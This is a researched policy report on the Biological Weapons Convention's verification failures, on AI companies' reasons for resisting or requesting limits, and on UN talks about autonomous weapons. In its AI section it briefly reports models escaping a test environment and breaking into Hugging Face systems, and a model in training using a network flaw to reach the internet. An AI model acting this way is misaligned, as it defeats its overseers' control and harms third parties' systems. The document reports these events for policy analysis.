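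The drafters wrote Article I before anyone had cloned a gene. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues did so in 1973, by moving pieces of DNA into bacteria that then copied them. If Article I had listed forbidden germs, a bacterium altered to resist antibiotics might have fallen outside it. As written, the article covers such a bacterium if someone makes it for a hostile purpose, and members have confirmed at their five-yearly review conferences that artificial agents count. It also covers AI-designed viruses that do not exist in nature. In Geneva in August 2026, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer raised recent reports of such work, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The report is part of a series in which Richard Guthrie has covered the Convention's meetings since 2006.

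Article I doesn't cover research, so members may study dangerous germs as long as they don't develop them into weapons. They may also grow such germs for protective purposes, such as testing a vaccine. The quantity test is less useful to inspectors for germs than for chemicals because germs multiply. A factory can't do much with a few grams of mustard gas, but it could use a few grams of anthrax to seed a fermenter and produce kilograms within days.

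### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Around 1973 it began to vastly expand its germ-weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. Scientists there used the new genetic methods to develop strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. The whole programme may have employed 60,000 people at its height. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production season, according to Ken Alibek, who had run it.

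In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody could insist on a visit to check. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading supporter of the ban, at first thought the Soviet explanation plausible. He could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

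Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials visited several of its sites in January 1991 and met evasion at most of them. In December Soviet officials visited American sites in return. Alibek, one of the visitors, had always believed that the United States was also secretly continuing its programme, but the abandoned buildings he saw convinced him that the Americans had stopped. He defected the following year. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme and ordered it to end. Russia's military laboratories have nevertheless stayed closed to foreign visitors, and since 2021 the US State Department has accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

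After this it was much harder to argue that a ban agreed early could do without inspections. The Soviet Union had used the treaty as cover for a weapons programme, and the American intelligence agencies that Nixon relied on had missed most of it. The American decision had also rested on a judgement that germ weapons were unlikely to be decisive. That may have looked right in 1969, but genetic methods gave governments reason to reconsider. If the chance in the example rises from 0.02 back to 0.2, the expected loss from a rival's undetected cheating rises from 1 to 10. The treaty's definition of a weapon was broad enough to cover the new methods, but its lack of inspections became far more dangerous.

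The Soviet case doesn't show that the world would have been safer without the ban. The Soviet programme was older than the treaty and would probably have grown anyway, and the Americans had ended theirs before the treaty existed. CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in an "underlying success", which is that biological weapons have not become as common as many people feared fifty years ago. The weapons' drawbacks surely contributed too. On the evidence so far, the ban was better at discouraging weaker states, as Nixon wanted, than at restraining the other superpower. But it did not stop all weaker states. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991.

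### Twenty-one measures and a protocol

In 1991 the Convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether anyone could check compliance with the ban. According to CBW Events, the group listed 21 possible on-site and off-site measures in September 1993 and reported that some would strengthen the Convention. The measures included monitoring scientific publications, auditing records, interviewing staff and taking samples. The experts thought that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could help. Members have not examined the science of verification as thoroughly since.

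A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the Convention. The group met from 1995 to 2001. At a three-week session in March 1997, it had 38 new working papers to consider (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). In March 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages.

Under Tóth's text, members would have declared their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites. A new organisation would have sent small teams on short visits to a random selection of these sites, mainly to check the declarations. The host government would have decided how much the teams saw, and the teams would have had no right to take samples. A more thorough investigation would have required one member to accuse another and win a majority vote in the organisation's executive council. Under the chemical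 weapons treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He said it would not help detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks required consensus, so they ended there. In December the United States also tried to abolish the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year without agreeing on anything.

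### What the drug companies wanted

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents the large American drug companies, explained its position in a series of papers from the mid-1990s. It supported the ban and accepted that companies might have to declare some sites, but it opposed routine and random visits. It would accept inspectors only when one state had formally accused another and other treaty members had agreed that there was a case to investigate. Even then, it wanted the company to decide what was confidential. European and Japanese trade associations joined it in a common position in 2000.

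The companies worried most that inspectors would take samples. A drug maker may spend years improving the microbe that produces its antibiotic or vaccine, and that microbe can be worth more than the building. Someone who took a few living cells could grow as many as the company has, which is not possible with a drop of solvent from a chemical plant. Even without samples, an expert visitor might learn a good deal from the layout of a plant or the settings on a fermenter. Companies also feared that visitors would contaminate sterile production lines, and that customers would hear only that inspectors had come looking for germ weapons.

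For years, drug companies cited one bad experience with inspections. After the Soviet disclosures, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's civilian sites, and in 1994 Russian officials went to two plants owned by Pfizer. One of them, in Indiana, occupied a factory that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons, which gave the Russians grounds for suspicion that had nothing to do with Pfizer's products.

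PhRMA also argued that the visits would not work, since a government that wanted biological weapons would be unlikely to make them in a Pfizer plant. But Biopreparat had hidden weapons work behind a civilian front, so outsiders had some reason to want to visit plants that looked ordinary.

### Could visits have been safe for trade secrets?

Several governments tested whether inspectors could learn what they needed without exposing commercial secrets. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant in 1993, Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996, and other European countries ran their own trials. The governments involved mostly reported that it was possible, provided that the company could use managed access, as chemical plants do. Supporters of the protocol also noted that drug companies regularly let government safety inspectors into their plants,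 and that some of the companies' sites were already open to inspection under the chemical treaty.

These trials were friendlier than real inspections would have been, because the companies had volunteered and the visitors came from governments they trusted. A safety inspector working under national law can go to prison for leaking a secret, but a company would have had less recourse against an international inspector who went home to work for a competitor. American firms also had less practice, because the United States ran few such trials with its drug industry. After the talks failed, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, consulted scientists and managers from American drug companies and found them more open to inspections than their trade association had been.

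On trade secrets alone, the supporters seem to have the stronger argument, because Tóth's text gave the host control over access and dropped the right to samples. But these protections also made violators harder to catch. The most successful biological inspections, in Iraq after 1991, depended on powers no drug company would have accepted. UN inspectors could go almost anywhere. They learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and about 17 tonnes of it was missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made germ weapons. Inspectors who saw only what Iraq chose to show them would probably have found very little.

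Mahley's two complaints, that the visits would reveal too much and detect too little, correspond to the two sides of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Both could be true for a technology like this, even though they may sound contradictory.

### Industry, biodefence or export controls?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that helped defeat the protocol. Daley thinks the technology made them harder to settle, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe would expect such difficulties with any technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But the nature of the technology doesn't explain why the United States rejected the text while its allies were ready to accept it.

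The drug industry's objections don't fully explain it either. European companies had taken the same position as American ones, yet European governments still wanted to finish the protocol. Industry's influence is easier to see in the protocol's text. Over six years the visits became shorter, rarer and more dependent on the host's consent, partly because American negotiators pressed for changes that PhRMA wanted. Washington could then dismiss the weakened protocol as unable to catch a cheat.

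The United States had more to hide in its biodefence laboratories than its allies did. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, and they may be right. But it closely resembled what the treaty forbids, and the United States had not mentioned it in the yearly reports that members exchange. Under the protocol, the United States would have had to declare more about such programmes and receive visitors at some of the laboratories.

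The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, and announced that December that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Biodefence secrecy and this scepticism probably explain the American decision better than trade secrets do, although trade secrets were easier to mention in public.

Export controls divided a different set of governments. Since 1985 the Australia Group, made up mostly of Western countries, has coordinated restrictions on selling equipment and materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, China, India and others argued that these restrictions broke the Convention's promise in Article X to share biology for peaceful purposes, and they wanted the protocol to limit them. Western governments refused to give up control over their own exports. Tóth's compromise satisfied neither side. Because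 the United States rejected the text first, the other critics never had to say whether they would have blocked it.

### Why the drug companies did not follow the chemical companies

American chemical manufacturers supported a chemical weapons treaty for fourteen years before negotiators finished it. Drug companies came to the talks on a biological weapons protocol after governments had begun drafting it, and mostly tried to limit what it would require of them. They never made a public promise like the one the chemical industry made at Canberra.

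The order of events probably explains much of this. During the chemical weapons talks, a company that fought inspections was also delaying the ban, and could look like a defender of poison gas. Biological weapons had been illegal since 1972, so a drug company could oppose the protocol and still truthfully say it supported the ban. Drug makers also had no recent scandal like napalm or Agent Orange, and the protocol, unlike the chemical treaty, had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out.

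Delay also gave industry more to lose from inspections. In 1972 the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and inspectors would have had few commercial secrets to learn. By the time governments tried to add inspections, companies had built large businesses on engineered cells. Industry might have accepted inspections more easily in 1972, but governments would not have agreed to them then. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection in principle, and the Americans and British thought germ weapons had too little military use to justify inspections.

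Biological weapons production was also harder to inspect than chemical weapons production. Inspectors could not check a plant's stocks against its records, as they do for chemicals, because a weapons-maker could grow what it needed from a vial of microbes and then clean the tank. Equipment and growth nutrient can be signs of weapons work, as they were in Iraq, but ordinary companies buy both.

### The Convention in 2026

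At least 184 states belong to the Convention, which still has no inspectorate. Its permanent office in Geneva has four staff, one of them in a temporary post, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of seven topics. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it could not complete a report at its session that December, so the chair called another for February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The August session adopted only a procedural report. By then delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text. But these agreements are provisional until the members accept the whole document, and on the first morning in August some delegations reopened paragraphs they had accepted in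 informal meetings. The group's last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference follows in 2027.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would not create inspections, even if adopted. It proposes another working group, on compliance and verification, to consider declarations, on-site measures and investigations. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, forty years after VEREX began. The draft would also expand the permanent office to seven staff and create a body to review new science.

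Members clearly agree that the new group should exist, but not on what it should do, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted to confine it to the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy old stocks. Other members wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology. The United States has also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. China called for a binding protocol with verification in November 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the Convention. A government that won't trust inspectors would still have to trust whoever built the system and supplied its data.

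Export controls are as divisive as they were in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the same disagreement between states that want easier access to materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse sales. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections to the draft as a whole, and either could block it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to ask whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons and contains no promise to share biological materials or technology.

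Industry has almost no part in this. The draft report lists governments, international agencies, non-governmental organisations and research institutes as participants, but gives companies no separate place. It encourages members to hold trial inspections "in close cooperation with the relevant industries" and to send the results to the new group, and it asks that any investigations protect "confidential proprietary rights". Both the trials and companies' involvement in them would be voluntary. The rules for biological inspections do not yet exist, so biotechnology companies could still help to shape them, as chemical companies did for chemical inspections.

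## Why do AI companies resist limits, and when do they ask for them?

American chemical manufacturers had stopped making weapons before they supported banning them. AI companies have more to lose, because a limit on frontier AI would apply to their main product. Yet on 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each called for limits on their own companies' work.

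### Stopping alone or stopping together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months and delays its next model by six weeks. It loses nearly half its lead if the rival carries on, but keeps all of it if the rival has to stop for six weeks too. So a company can sensibly refuse to stop alone and still ask for a law that makes everyone stop, much as the two governments in the drone example each wanted a ban but would not hold back without one.

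A company risks little by asking for a joint limit if nobody expects its rivals to agree, so such requests are weak evidence of what it would accept. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it said a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic mentioned the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

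Investors are another reason for companies to keep developing new models. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and a company that has just raised that much will not want to disappoint its new shareholders. But when Amodei announced eleven days later that he was delaying the next model by at least six weeks, the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors did not visibly punish the delay.

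Outside checks threaten trade secrets, as they did for chemical and drug companies. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. The team may examine unreleased models and selected training data. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short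 of what Altman had promised.

Companies also have reason to object to rules based on a technical measure that may soon be out of date, such as computing power, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Of OpenAI's two overlapping safety policies, the *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework, which defines the company's own approach to the most serious risks, does not. But OpenAI has not found a lasting alternative. In November it proposed basing limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI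 also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

### What a company could gain from rules

Rules that apply to all AI companies would let a cautious company keep its precautions without falling behind. After security failures in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its models more closely during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

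A company may fear its rivals' accidents as well as its own, because the public might blame the whole industry for one firm's disaster. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it.

Caution can also attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused the Pentagon's demands in early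 2026.

Liability gives companies mixed incentives. A company that may have to pay for harm done by its models has reason to want a law that defines adequate care, and would like compliance to be a complete defence in court. Amodei wants such a law, but in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability.

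Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that some critics suspect established companies want rules in order to gain influence over industry standards and reduce competition. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. That would spare most small firms the paperwork, but a start-up that grew strong enough to challenge OpenAI would have to meet standards that OpenAI helped write.

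### Rules on military use

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its new principles. Microsoft and Amazon, which were not bound by the same promise, stayed in. Google removed the promise in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change on the company's blog by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

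Anthropic set narrower limits, refusing only two uses of Claude, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sold Claude to national security agencies for strategic planning and intelligence analysis, and Claude was the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. Mother Jones lists Claude among the tools the Pentagon has used in the war against Iran.

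After negotiations failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced at the end of February 2026 that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal decision, on 3 March, excludes Claude from the military's systems and bars defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. No rule required other AI companies to refuse the same uses. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that it said prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

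Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

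The appeals court did not find that Anthropic had acted with hostile intent, but held that the second law didn't require it. The Pentagon only had to show that its concern was reasonable. The Pentagon cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions, and a possible military operation that, according to Anthropic, would have broken Claude's terms of use. It feared people could die if Claude refused requests during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

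In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 18 November, when the government urged the full court to deny it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

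The Pentagon contract was worth about a four-hundredth of what Anthropic later raised from investors, but losing defence contractors' business could cost the company much more. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former officials argue that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to such a designation. A company that sets its own rules for military use may therefore lose sales to a less scrupulous rival, and its largest potential customer may also treat those rules as a security threat.

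### Delays to training and release

OpenAI delayed its work several times in 2026. In July its models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told the government it would delay Astra's release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

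On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model improves by receiving rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of other Astra projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rivals did not have to stop, and OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

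The next halt was broader but shorter. On 20 September a model in training used an error in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the episode. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that the company expects its new safety requirements to slow future releases. Its rivals could again carry on during the halt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the halt had hurt the company competitively, and that they had made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

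Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei moved the start from November to January and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay doesn't bind other companies, and it may set Anthropic back more than its length suggests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, although work on existing models can continue in the meantime.

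### Promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain public goals that the company grades itself against. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

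In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another company released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Both companies held back, OpenAI under a written policy and Anthropic nine months after dropping its promise, so the promises were a poor guide to whether a company would stop. But when a company says in advance what would make it pause, outsiders have a standard to judge it by. Without that standard, a company relying on its own discretion can always say that the time to pause hasn't come.

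### What companies ask of Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to pass mandatory rules, but they have published clearer positions on principles than on particular frontier bills. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", without naming a federal bill. He endorsed four California bills, including one to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and he said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider.

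In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers publish test results and regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. By November Amodei went much further, proposing that authorities be able to block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, so that AI could not speed up its own development unchecked. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require. Amodei also asked for three bills on advanced chips, which would mostly hold back Chinese competitors.

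A federal law could override state laws, which American lawyers call preemption. This would give companies a single national standard, which would be easier to follow than many state ones. Amodei nevertheless wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Lehane hopes states will adopt similar rules, which Congress could later make national.

The companies have also accepted some common terms without a law. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a White House accord. Under it, the companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and assign oversight to a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies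 should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Every signatory to the accord makes the same commitments, but there are no penalties for breaking them, so the accord does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will cheat. Two months later, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

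### Does restraint last only while it is cheap?

Amodei believes that companies can show by example that responsible practices are possible. Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic did, although no law required it. OpenAI's pauses showed that a large company can stop training its best models and start again, and it has since built a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is some evidence that companies could carry out a government order to stop, though the government would still need a way to check that they had.

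The opposite view is that companies keep their promises only until competition makes them hard to keep. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's reasoning about pausing alone, but considers it significant that the industry's most safety-focused company dropped its founding promise without being forced to. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for stricter AI rules, blames the companies for the competition they now cite as an excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

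The lengths of the delays mostly support the sceptics. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic has so far committed to six weeks, all shorter than the few months that typically separate American competitors. Google's promise lasted longer, but the company abandoned it as governments were becoming major buyers of AI. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions for nine months, despite losing military business and a court case. The publicity may have offset some of these losses, but the company could not have counted on that when it refused.

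Amodei says he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. Another six weeks would bring the delay to about three months, which would use up nearly all of the lead held by the company in the example above unless its competitors stopped too.

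## What limits on military and frontier AI are governments discussing, and what blocks them?

A company can delay its own model, but only governments can restrict an army or make every laboratory stop at the same time. Governments are discussing limits on autonomous weapons, on AI in nuclear command and, much more vaguely, on frontier models. Some of this technology is already in use, so it is too late to limit it in advance.

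### Which applications are still immature?

Among military uses of AI, drone guidance is the furthest along. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach.

Armies also use software to find targets. Early in the Gaza war, an Israeli system called Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as potential targets. Its operators often spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorising a strike, although the system had a reported error rate of 10 percent, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

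In both cases a person still makes part of the decision. The drone pilot chooses the target before software steers the final approach, and an officer approved the targets Lavender proposed. The Geneva talks are about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, activists say armed drones with that ability have already appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely. Drones caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones.

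Much less is known about AI in nuclear command. Shaw and colleagues write that software that advises commanders may change how nuclear rivals interpret warnings, but they cite no case in which it has. Researchers may never know whether it does, because only a nuclear crisis would fully test it.

The future abilities of frontier models are the most disputed. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree even about whether a slower race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies mainly in a long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because hurried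 companies and states cut corners. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, since nobody could rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a government might still attack a rival it believed was close to that ability.

Some capabilities of frontier models are no longer in dispute. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations and successfully breached roughly four. In April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts both episodes.

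### The talks in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They held three informal expert meetings and set up a formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding.

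The Convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this rule to block treaty negotiations. No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which passed one on the subject in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

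In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*). The resulting working paper (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025) lists France, Germany and Pakistan among its sponsors, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Britain. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate.

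The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the start of September 2026. It characterises the weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, calls for human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risk. But according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the agreed elements also omit traceability, predictability and reliability, and do not cover the kind of AI target selection Israel used in Gaza. Target selection is one of the military uses of AI for which there is most evidence.

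At the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree on a treaty within a year. The United States proposed taking five years to discuss optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia objected on the first day to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate, so most of the week's talks were held in private.

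By the last night, delegates had a draft that would have opened negotiations on a framework protocol. The protocol would mostly have set out how existing law applies to these weapons, and might have added further rules. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia (both remarks are in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

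Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference president said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. As a compromise, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

It is hard to tell how many states wanted a binding treaty, because a government can join calls to negotiate an "instrument" without promising to be bound by one. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which summarises The Guardian's report, describes European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, but also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The German foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support something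 else if everyone could accept it.

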